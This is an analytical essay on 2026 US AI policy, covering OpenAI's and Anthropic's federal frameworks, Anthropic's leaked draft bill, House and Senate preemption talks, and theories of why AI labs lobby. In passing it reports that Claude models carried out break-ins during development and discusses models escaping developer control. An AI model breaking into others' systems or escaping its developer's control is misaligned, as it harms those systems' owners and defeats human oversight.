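OpenAI did endorse four California bills that were awaiting the governor's signature. They covered independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, children's chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not previously supported some of them and said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. He had warned states against "policy creep" in July, but now wrote that making state laws consistent "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

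He was a little generous about OpenAI's past when he listed SB 53 among the laws it had supported, because the company was not on record as a supporter just before the bill passed.

The September statement also went further on incidents than the June blueprint, which had asked for reports about deployed models. OpenAI now wanted companies to notify any organization whose systems a model had broken into during development or testing. It also wanted governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop, but did not ask Congress for a power to stop it.

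Democrats then won the House in the November midterms. H.R. 9925 will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. In the new House, Democrats will chair the committees and control the schedule, so Trahan has less need to offer preemption to Obernolte, a Republican.

On November 19, about two weeks after the election, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with what she called "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws that protect people more than the federal law does would remain in force. New York could keep any stricter rules, and California could require incident reports within 24 hours even though the federal deadline was 72 hours. This would also close most of the gap in the July text, as long as courts treated an existing state requirement as more protective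 than a federal one that had not yet taken effect. Courts would also have to settle other comparisons, such as whether a state law with a shorter deadline but fewer covered companies is "more protective".

A federal floor would leave out the last step of reverse federalism. Congress would adopt the states' common rules, but states could still add to them, and a company would have to follow the strictest state's rule on each point. That is close to the patchwork OpenAI had wanted to end. The timing suggests that the election influenced the change more than anything a lab or advocacy group said, although critics had been asking for weaker preemption since June.

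The change also gives the industry less reason to support the bill. In 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the value of preempting three frontier laws. But it shows what the industry hoped to gain from a federal bill, and a floor would provide almost none of that.

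Trahan had not yet released the revision's full text when Broadband Breakfast reported on it on November 29. A new version would also have to pass the Senate and be signed by Trump, whose March framework had asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump could get more preemption by waiting for a different bill, and the Democrats could keep the state laws if no bill passed.

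## Anthropic's June 2026 framework, its leaked draft bill and the Senate talks

Anthropic published its federal plan on June 10, 2026, a week after OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted the government to test the most capable models but not to stop their release. Anthropic wanted developers to test their own models and hire outside evaluators to review the results, but it also wanted a government agency to have the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft kept the blocking power but attached so many conditions that several people who had often sided with Anthropic preferred the FRONTIER Act. Three senators were negotiating another bill at the time, and according to one report, Anthropic was holding it up.

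### The Advanced AI Framework

The plan came with an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It compared the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei wrote that four years earlier AI models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they now did most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the government to go beyond Trump's executive order of the week before, which asked for voluntary tests of hacking ability. He wanted mandatory tests that also covered biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

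The Advanced AI Framework would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 200 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after training on about 8 trillion tokens. The financial test excludes more companies, and 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, named only five that would qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. As in Anthropic's 2025 proposal, a start-up with no customers would be covered if it spent enough on research.

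Anthropic limited the framework to four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would test for each one and publish a safety framework, a system card for each major release, and a risk report at least every six months. The report would have to contain enough public information for an outsider to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, whereas California caps penalties at a flat $1 million per violation.

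The proposed rule on incidents was much weaker. Developers would have 15 days to report a loss of control, and would have to report it only if it had killed or injured someone. California's legislature had added the same limit in September 2025. The proposal would therefore probably not have required Anthropic to report the break-ins by Claude models that the company disclosed in July.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start hiring at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, question the company about them, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's conclusions. This is more demanding than the compliance audit in Illinois. Anthropic acknowledged that few such evaluators existed and that companies might look for a lenient one. It suggested that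 the government rate evaluators, assign the best ones at random, pay them from a common fund, and perhaps eventually do the evaluations itself.

The second half of the framework covered defenses against attacks that testing fails to prevent. Anthropic wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and governments to stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. It also wanted the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each in less than seven days. None of the October draft's reported terms came from this half.

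### The options for stopping a model

Anthropic didn't settle on one way to stop a dangerous model. It offered lawmakers a set of options, starting with an agency that would review companies' reports and evaluations and could act if it found any of four violations:

1. The company had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
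3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the company or prohibit it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to prevent abuse of this power. Congress could make the agency sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself, with temporary orders or a fast-tracked case in an emergency. Congress could also prohibit the agency from acting on its own view of a model's risk, so that it could act only on the four violations, and require it to treat equally capable models alike.

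Lawmakers could combine these options freely, so it is hard to say how strong a power Anthropic was endorsing. In one version, an official could halt a company's next release because its evaluator had too little access. In another, the official could only ask a judge to impose a fine. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the web page introducing the plan, called for authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases, which would fit either version.

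Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state law unless it passed a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, preemption should cover only the functions Congress had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators. Anthropic also said that courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor, that people should still be able to sue under state law, and that companies should get no immunity for obeying the federal rules. OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, would have preempted all state laws aimed at the same risks.

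Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the administration used export controls to force the company to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic had wanted protection from government overreach before then. The framework already included the court option, and in 2024 the company had complained that SB 1047 let California's attorney general seek injunctions too freely. But the forced withdrawal may help explain why the October draft leaned so heavily toward restraining the government.

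The framework may have influenced the FRONTIER Act, which gained its emergency blocking power six weeks later. Anthropic had suggested temporary orders that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them, and the act's provisional orders last at most 45 days. The evidence of influence is slight, because temporary emergency orders are common in other areas of law, the act lets the commerce secretary continue the restriction without going to court, and the sponsors did not credit Anthropic. The withdrawal of Fable 5 would have given them a reason to write such a provision anyway.

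### What the draft bill kept

Politico published its report and the draft on October 16, citing three people with knowledge of Anthropic's efforts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarized Politico's account of the terms. The Commerce Department could get a model blocked only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The table compares the framework with the draft, using that account and Hashim's analysis in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

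| Subject | Framework, June | Draft bill, October | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, public reports, whistleblower protection | Required | Required | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days | Kept |
| Grounds for blocking | Any of four violations | Imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Three dropped, the fourth narrowed |
| Risks that can justify blocking | Four, including automated research | Three | Automated research dropped |
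| Who decides | The agency or a court | A federal court in Washington, D.C. | More restrictive option chosen |
| Evidence needed | A violation, such as an evaluator's finding of significant risk | Commerce's own detailed case | Conflict |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards, perhaps licenses | Registration and self-certification | Standards dropped |
| Evaluators' pay | Perhaps from a common fund | The lab may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Common fund dropped |
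| Agency rules | Updated as AI advances, with limits on discretion | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Conflict |
| Preemption | Only if the federal law is as strong as the framework's strongest measures | State rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and state orders suspending models | Conflict |
| Lawsuits under state common law | Preserved | Preserved | Kept |

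The draft bill would require Commerce to prove more in court than the framework's court option would. If an evaluator concluded that a new model would give terrorists serious help with a biological weapon, and the company released it anyway, Commerce could win under the framework's option by showing that both things had happened. Under the draft, it would have to prove the danger itself. Judges normally give some weight to an agency's technical judgments, but the draft would have the court decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. A judge with no background in biology or AI might have to choose between the government's experts and the company's.

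The draft also left a gap in its deadline for evaluators, who would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator that discovered a serious problem in the first week of a two-month review could apparently wait until the end to report it.

The draft did not meet the main condition Anthropic had set for preemption in June. It would have displaced state laws while leaving out the standards for evaluators and most of the grounds for blocking a model. It would probably have ended Illinois's mandatory audits, and states could not have written their own standards to replace the missing federal ones. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations had earlier told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger laws.

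### The critics' case

Shakeel Hashim, who covers AI policy for the publication Transformer, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could prevent stronger regulation later. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to use licensed assessors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected that, without licensing, evaluators would compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had made a similar objection to the Illinois law, but it is stronger against Anthropic's draft because Commerce would depend on these evaluators to learn that a model was dangerous.

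Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had defended SB 1047 alongside Anthropic's amendments, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The judge would still hear a good deal about that harm, since Commerce would need to prove a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage to win. But courts ordinarily weigh the harm on both sides when deciding whether to grant an injunction, and listing only one side in the statute could lead a judge to give it extra weight.

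Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. According to Politico, it also barred any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending one. The FRONTIER Act similarly limits federal officials, but it lets the commerce secretary act first and defend the decision afterward, whereas Anthropic's draft would have left the government with only a court case, which it might lose.

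Hashim also objected to the draft's rigidity. Commerce could never have raised the standards for evaluators or defined what counted as a safe model, and because the draft preempted state laws, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year. A company that believes this has little reason to want rules that only an act of Congress can change. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a law that preempts state rules should at least let federal rules evolve.

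Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the government needed to be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI might be irreversible. He pointed out that officials had already done this to Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged the country's relations with its allies. He thought a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge in court would be better for everyone. He also worried that by circulating the draft, Anthropic was signaling that it would accept terms he considered unacceptable.

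Hashim, one of the draft's critics, thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in how it handled company security, models escaping containment and automated AI research. The draft did not make automated research a ground for blocking a model, but addressed it in other provisions. It also protected whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act did not.

Hashim attributed the rest to self-interest, saying that Anthropic wanted to protect itself after a "capricious" government had targeted it. Mowshowitz similarly thought Anthropic feared having rules enforced against it more than the government being unable to enforce rules at all. The draft's terms fit this explanation, but they are also consistent with Anthropic's 2024 position on SB 1047, which it took before any administration had targeted it. The company has long trusted public disclosure and lawsuits more than officials who can act before any harm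 occurs.

### Anthropic's replies in October

Anthropic first defended the draft without reservation. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The claim that the draft represented the framework's proposals was hard to support, since it omitted several of the main recommendations.

Within a few days, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz reprinted. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices already working on the subject. The text did not include everything the company wanted. Some ideas, such as Amodei's proposals that September for slowing AI development, were too new for Anthropic to have worked out whether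 or how to turn them into law.

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He also noted that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited state regulation, so anyone who wanted a federal law had to offer them something. That was a fair account of the politics before the midterms, but it is a better argument for preempting a few state rules in exchange for a strong federal law than for the trade in the draft.

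On blocking, Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He agreed that the standard of proof should not be so high that Commerce never used the power, but did not promise to lower it. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace comparison helped his side. Under the federal workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order from a judge before the employer is told about the case. A system that starts in court can therefore move very fast if it allows such orders. The framework had suggested temporary orders of this kind.

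Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. That seems to conflict with the language Politico quoted, unless another clause made an exception. If he was right, officials could still have done to another model what they did to Fable 5, and Anthropic would have gained less protection than its critics thought.

He defended the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion by saying that it came directly from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it. California does use the same numbers, but to define which risks companies must plan for and report on. The draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model. It also required the risk to be imminent, while California's definition requires it only to be "material". The FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on an imminent catastrophic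 risk too, so this objection applies to both bills.

Several reports noted that none of the incidents disclosed that summer had come close to the threshold. This is weaker evidence against the draft than it seems, because the test concerns the harm a model might cause, so Commerce could have acted before anyone died. But it would have had to persuade a judge that a disaster on a scale nobody had yet seen was about to happen.

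### Amodei's account in December

Amodei gave his own explanation on December 7, in a post on X replying to a critic. A full Chinese translation appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative form, and he had told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic meant what it had published. He took responsibility for two mistakes: the team had presented the language in a form that looked like a complete bill, and the preemption section was too broad.

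He also said he had not read the draft, whereas for SB 1047 he had personally written several alternative designs for the bill and much of Anthropic's letter to the legislature. He said that if the October draft had been a serious attempt to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with lawmakers in Washington. He described the draft as one piece of a long process to which many others would contribute, not as the start of a negotiation over what AI safety law should look like in 2027.

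Cimino had also said in October that the offices asked for the text and that it was incomplete, which supports part of Amodei's account. But that account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that Congress should act on these policies. The preemption clause also undermines the idea that the draft was only a first piece. If Congress had passed the draft, states could no longer have supplied many of the missing parts, and Anthropic would have had to hope that Congress returned to the subject. Whether or not Amodei had read the draft, the offices that received it had good reason to treat it as Anthropic's position.

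Amodei argued that a rule on blocking models can sound stricter but turn out to be weaker. In his view, an agency free to stop any model it likes may never develop a rigorous process and may end up approving too much, while an agency that must justify itself to a court tends to be more careful. This is plausible, and he offered it as an insight from Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models. But it supports requiring officials to explain their decisions, which the FRONTIER Act also does. It doesn't show that a judge should have to agree before the agency can block a model, or that the judge should ignore the agency's expertise.

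Amodei was less reliable when he said Anthropic was the first large AI company to support mandatory testing with a real power to block releases. Altman had asked the Senate for exactly that in May 2023, and Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month. Amodei's claim is true only of the period after both companies stopped asking for such rules.

Amodei's account of SB 53 is more useful for judging influence. He said that Anthropic wrote an earlier, stronger draft that was one of the inputs to California's bill, and that Wiener later had to compromise to keep at least one other large AI company neutral. Amodei has an interest in saying this, but if it is accurate, Anthropic was more involved in the drafting than one could tell from the dates of its July 2025 proposal and Wiener's amendments. It would also mean that another lab helped weaken the bill without publicly opposing it.

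Amodei promised that Anthropic would support five measures he had proposed in an essay published the week before: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, waiting periods to slow AI's self-improvement, and a power to block models on safety grounds. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Amodei also said federal law should mainly set a floor for the states. In June, Anthropic had accepted that a strong enough federal law could replace state rules on the same functions. The new position is closer to the one Trahan had announced in November, after Democrats won the House.

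It is unclear whether Anthropic will put any of this into a bill. Seven weeks after Cimino promised new preemption language, Amodei said he was not sure the company would write more legislative text, and that an informal framework for lawmakers to draw on might work better. But he said he would be deeply involved in lobbying for AI safety laws in the coming months, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reported.

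### The Senate negotiations

While Anthropic was circulating its draft, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill mattered more than most AI proposals because Thune controls the Senate's schedule and Cruz chairs the committee that would probably handle it. The 2023 licensing framework had no such support.

The senators did not publish a text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports the terms that Reuters described in September. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The duty of care resembled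 the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047, which Anthropic had helped shape in 2024.

Under the Senate plan, the government would act first and the company would have to sue to undo the decision. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to sue first, and the model would stay available unless the government won. A two-month case could therefore keep a safe model off the market for that long under the Senate plan, or leave a dangerous one on it under Anthropic's.

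On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations had stalled and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election.

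One disagreement was over who would test the models. Klobuchar said any deal had to make developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, and some safety groups also wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks from biological and nuclear threats, a narrower subject than the House bill covered. He had also canceled a markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

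President Trump was a bigger obstacle. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Thune thought guardrails for frontier models made sense but that Trump did not see a role for Congress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also described Trump as opposed to regulation. Thune was more hopeful a week later, saying that Trump was "not really dug in" on the question (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Even if Thune was right, Republican senators had little reason to take a difficult vote until they knew whether Trump would sign the bill.

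### Whether Anthropic held up a deal

Around October 22, Punchbowl News reported that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. According to Newsquawk, a financial news service that relayed the report, Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about AI systems' risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". Anthropic is not known to have responded directly to the report.

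Public disclosure, which Anthropic had been asking for since 2025, would have made the bill stricter, but meeting its objection to the injunction power would have made the bill weaker. The phrase is unclear, because courts issue injunctions and agencies usually have to ask for them. It most likely refers to a standing power for Commerce to get models blocked, or to keep them blocked, more easily than Anthropic's draft allowed. If so, the objection was consistent with the draft and with what Cimino was saying in public that same week.

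The report relied on unnamed sources, and negotiators whose talks had been failing for a month had a motive to blame a company already in trouble over its leaked draft. The dispute over testing and the president's opposition both predated the leak. But the basic claim is believable. Amodei argued in December that SB 1047 was unlikely to become law unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that SB 53 had needed the same. If senators thought similarly about their bill, an objection from the lab best known for wanting regulation would have worried them more than one from a lab that usually opposed it.

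If the report is accurate, Anthropic had more influence over the Senate bill in October than its published framework is known to have had on any federal bill. Its influence would have been limited to whether and when the senators introduced the bill. The bill would probably have failed in 2026 even with Anthropic's support, because the senators would still have needed 60 votes, agreement with the House, and the signature of a president who had shown no wish to sign, all in the last weeks of a Congress.

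The delay could still affect what a later bill contains. The senators are not known to have introduced a bill by early December. From January they will have to negotiate with a House run by Democrats, who have less reason to accept preemption.

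## Why labs propose the rules they do

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a federal power to block dangerous models, and in October it reportedly objected to one version of that power. OpenAI has taken three different positions on testing since 2023. Both companies probably have several motives, since neither a desire for less regulation nor a concern for safety would explain this behavior on its own. Some of those motives lead to the same proposal.

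### Seven incentives

Outsiders have to infer a lab's motives from what it does when two possible motives favor different actions. The table lists the main candidates, what each predicts, and what evidence would count against it.

| Incentive | What a lab moved by it would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One national rule is cheaper than many | Seek preemption whatever the federal rule contains | Accepting a federal floor |
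| Fixed costs weigh more on smaller rivals | Seek expensive duties that cover small companies | Seeking exemptions for them |
| Codifying existing practice costs little | Propose its own procedures as law | Proposing duties it doesn't yet meet |
| A mild law can forestall a strict one | Back a mild bill once a strict one looks likely | Backing strict rules when nothing threatens |
| Clear limits protect against arbitrary officials | Ask for courts, deadlines and narrow powers | Asking for broad official discretion |
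| Binding rules stop careless rivals from gaining ground | Seek strong enforcement against every frontier company | Weakening enforcement |
| Safety advocacy helps with reputation and hiring | Speak in public, spend little on passing a bill | Working hard for a bill out of sight |

The cost incentives could be large. If complying with a frontier law cost $5 million a year in staff, lawyers and auditors, whatever the size of the company, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 percent of it on compliance. A developer with $20 million would spend 25 percent and might have to close.

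If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, as California does for most of its duties, the small developer pays nothing. The heaviest burden falls on a company just over the threshold, which pays 1 percent of its revenue. That is 40 times the large developer's share, but not ruinous. The threshold does give companies a reason to stay below it, because one that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more and owes $5 million more. But a large lab can no longer use the law to get rid of start-ups.

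A spending test changes the result less than one might expect. If a start-up is covered only because it spends $1 billion a year on research, $5 million is half a percent of that.

The savings from a single national rule are also small for the biggest labs. If each additional state added $1 million in separate reports and legal advice, 20 states would cost the developer with $20 billion in revenue 0.1 percent of that revenue. Savings that small hardly explain the effort OpenAI has put into preemption. Labs are probably more worried that, without preemption, one state will pass a much stricter law than the rest. A lab trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so if New York had kept its ban on releasing high-risk models, a lab might have had to meet New York's standard nationally or stop selling there.

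Companies can also gain from a rule that costs them money. Suppose two labs each earn $10 billion before paying for precautions, which cost each lab $1 billion. If only one lab skips them, it takes $2 billion of business from the other. Each lab that skips them also costs both labs $1 billion apiece in expected losses from accidents and public anger. Each lab therefore earns more by skipping precautions, whatever the other does, but if both skip them, each earns $8 billion. A rule requiring both to take precautions would leave each with $9 billion.

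| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Lab takes precautions | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| Lab skips them | $11 billion | $8 billion |

Suppose two competing labs would each earn $2 billion more by skipping safety precautions, whatever the other does. Both skip them and earn $8 billion each, though each would have earned $9 billion if both had taken them. A law requiring the precautions would therefore make both labs richer. Amodei made a similar argument in 2025 when he warned that competition could erode voluntary safety policies.

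In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found a related effect in a mathematical model of a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak rule covering only the specialist could make the product less safe, while a stronger rule covering both could leave both better off, because each could rely on the other to do its part. The model concerns a supplier and its customer, so it supports the argument about rival labs only by analogy.

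### Theories of why companies seek regulation

According to the best-known economic theory, companies seek regulation because they profit from it. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, wrote in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). He thought an industry could want four things from the state: subsidies, control over who enters the market, restrictions on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. In his account, politicians supply these in return for votes and money.

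Stigler's list of four benefits that industries seek from government fits parts of the labs' record. OpenAI asked for subsidies in the form of tax credits and guaranteed government purchases of computing. Licensing would have controlled entry to the market. Export controls on chips slow Chinese developers, who make substitutes for American models. But no lab is known to have asked the government to fix prices, and several of the duties that labs have endorsed, such as publishing test results, bring none of these benefits.

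Dickinson, a law professor, adds the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why industries usually win such contests. A rule that benefits one industry is worth a great deal to a few companies, which organize to get it. Its cost falls on millions of people, none of whom loses enough to make fighting it worthwhile. Dickinson concludes that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that most of the restraint should instead come from courts applying general law, such as the law of negligence and fraud.

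Olson's explanation fits preemption poorly. The companies had the concentrated interest and still lost twice in 2025, because governors, attorneys general and musicians also had something specific to lose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also opposes a central AI regulator, objects more broadly that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors. It expects pressure from other groups whose business AI threatens, including lawyers, schools, health care providers and media companies. Congress could therefore pass AI rules that serve one of these groups rather than the labs.

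In his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle offered a different account. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers had money to contribute. Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, casting people who feared AI as the Baptists and some chief executives as the bootleggers.

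Yandle's theory is harder to apply when one company could play both roles. A lab may believe its models are dangerous and also expect to profit from a law about them. But the roles differ on enforcement, since a Baptist would want the police to arrest bootleggers too, while a bootlegger would prefer a law that closed the liquor shops and left him alone. By analogy, the clearest sign of a lab's sincerity should be whether it supports effective enforcement against itself.

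In their 2006 article "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy", Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained lobbying as help for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist's client, without assuming that it changes anyone's mind. Legislators have too few staff to work on every cause they support, so they do more on a subject when a lobbyist gives them free research, political intelligence and draft text. The theory predicts that lobbyists will spend most of their time with allies, which would make little sense if their job were to win over opponents.

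This fits Anthropic's conduct particularly well. Anthropic says it supplied draft text to congressional offices already working on AI and for SB 53, whose author had wanted a frontier law since 2024. The company did not have to persuade a legislator to care about AI safety in either case. The help can still change a bill, because a busy office may keep a definition or a preemption clause it would not have written itself. A study of votes would miss this influence, since the legislator would have voted the same way without the help.

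### What researchers have found about AI companies

Kevin Wei, a researcher at RAND and Harvard, and three colleagues studied how companies influence AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They asked about the companies' goals, showed the interviewees a list of ways to exert influence, and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories.

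Interviewees named agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) in 15 of the 17 sessions. They named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 sessions, influence over academics through funding and computing power in ten, and the selective release of information in nine. More than a year before SB 53 made voluntary safety policies such as Anthropic's a legal duty, one interviewee thought that they "essentially set the agenda for regulation".

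Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none, whereas critics in 2023 usually accused labs of wanting strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One said that barriers to entry did not matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", which agrees with the arithmetic above. Another thought AI companies had no reason to want such barriers yet because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That argument has become much weaker since 2024.

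The interviewees disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A policy analyst thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. A group of grantmakers thought a company might support rules for political advantage when its rivals were doing something unpopular.

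These were outsiders' opinions, because Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Showing interviewees a list of influence methods may also have prompted some answers. The counts show how many interviewees considered a method important, not how often it worked.

Whether any of this amounts to regulatory capture depends on the definition. Wei and colleagues require both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest, and most of their interviewees did not think US policy met that definition. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would have had trouble agreeing on what the public interest was. By contrast, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

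Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety work can itself be a way of avoiding regulation. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding existing law and changing future law. For each technology or practice they examine that companies promote as protective, they compare how companies describe it with its possible effect on regulation. Encryption, for example, protects users' messages, but it also spares a company from handing them over to investigators.

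Their most relevant example is AI model testing. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to support voluntary promises about when a model needs more safeguards, but that the science of testing is too young to support binding law. Yew and Judge think these claims reinforce each other, because each new research grant or government testing partnership makes the voluntary system look more respectable while lawmakers wait for the science to mature. They quote OpenAI calling risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023 and Anthropic making a similar point about SB 1047 in 2024.

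The pattern is real, but Anthropic is a weaker example than the quotation suggests, because it was also asking California to impose binding duties at the time. OpenAI is a better example, since it opposed SB 1047 outright. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* draws a similar contrast between the industry's enthusiasm for testing partnerships with the government and its fight against the bill.

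Yew and Judge's method shows that a safety practice could serve a company's political interests, but not that the company adopted it for that reason. It could not establish that safety techniques fail to protect anyone or that companies adopt them in bad faith, and Yew and Judge claim neither. Their account also predicts that labs will keep preferring voluntary commitments, yet by mid-2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for mandatory tests. The tests OpenAI proposed would not have stopped a release.

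The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examines whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. The team collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI, then removed duplicates, mass mailings and anything under two pages, which left 2,664. They used AI models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

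Comments from universities, governments, trade associations and advocacy organizations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, which suggests some companies leave the legal argument to the groups that represent them. Organizations in every sector commonly cited their own work, but 38 organizations, only ten of them businesses, accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

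Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through superior information. They also criticized companies for calling for "evidence-based policymaking" while citing little evidence. That criticism is fair for business as a whole, but it may not apply to the labs, because the study's business category includes every kind of company that commented. A lab's most valuable information is also often its own unpublished data, which needs no citation and which the lab can present in a meeting.

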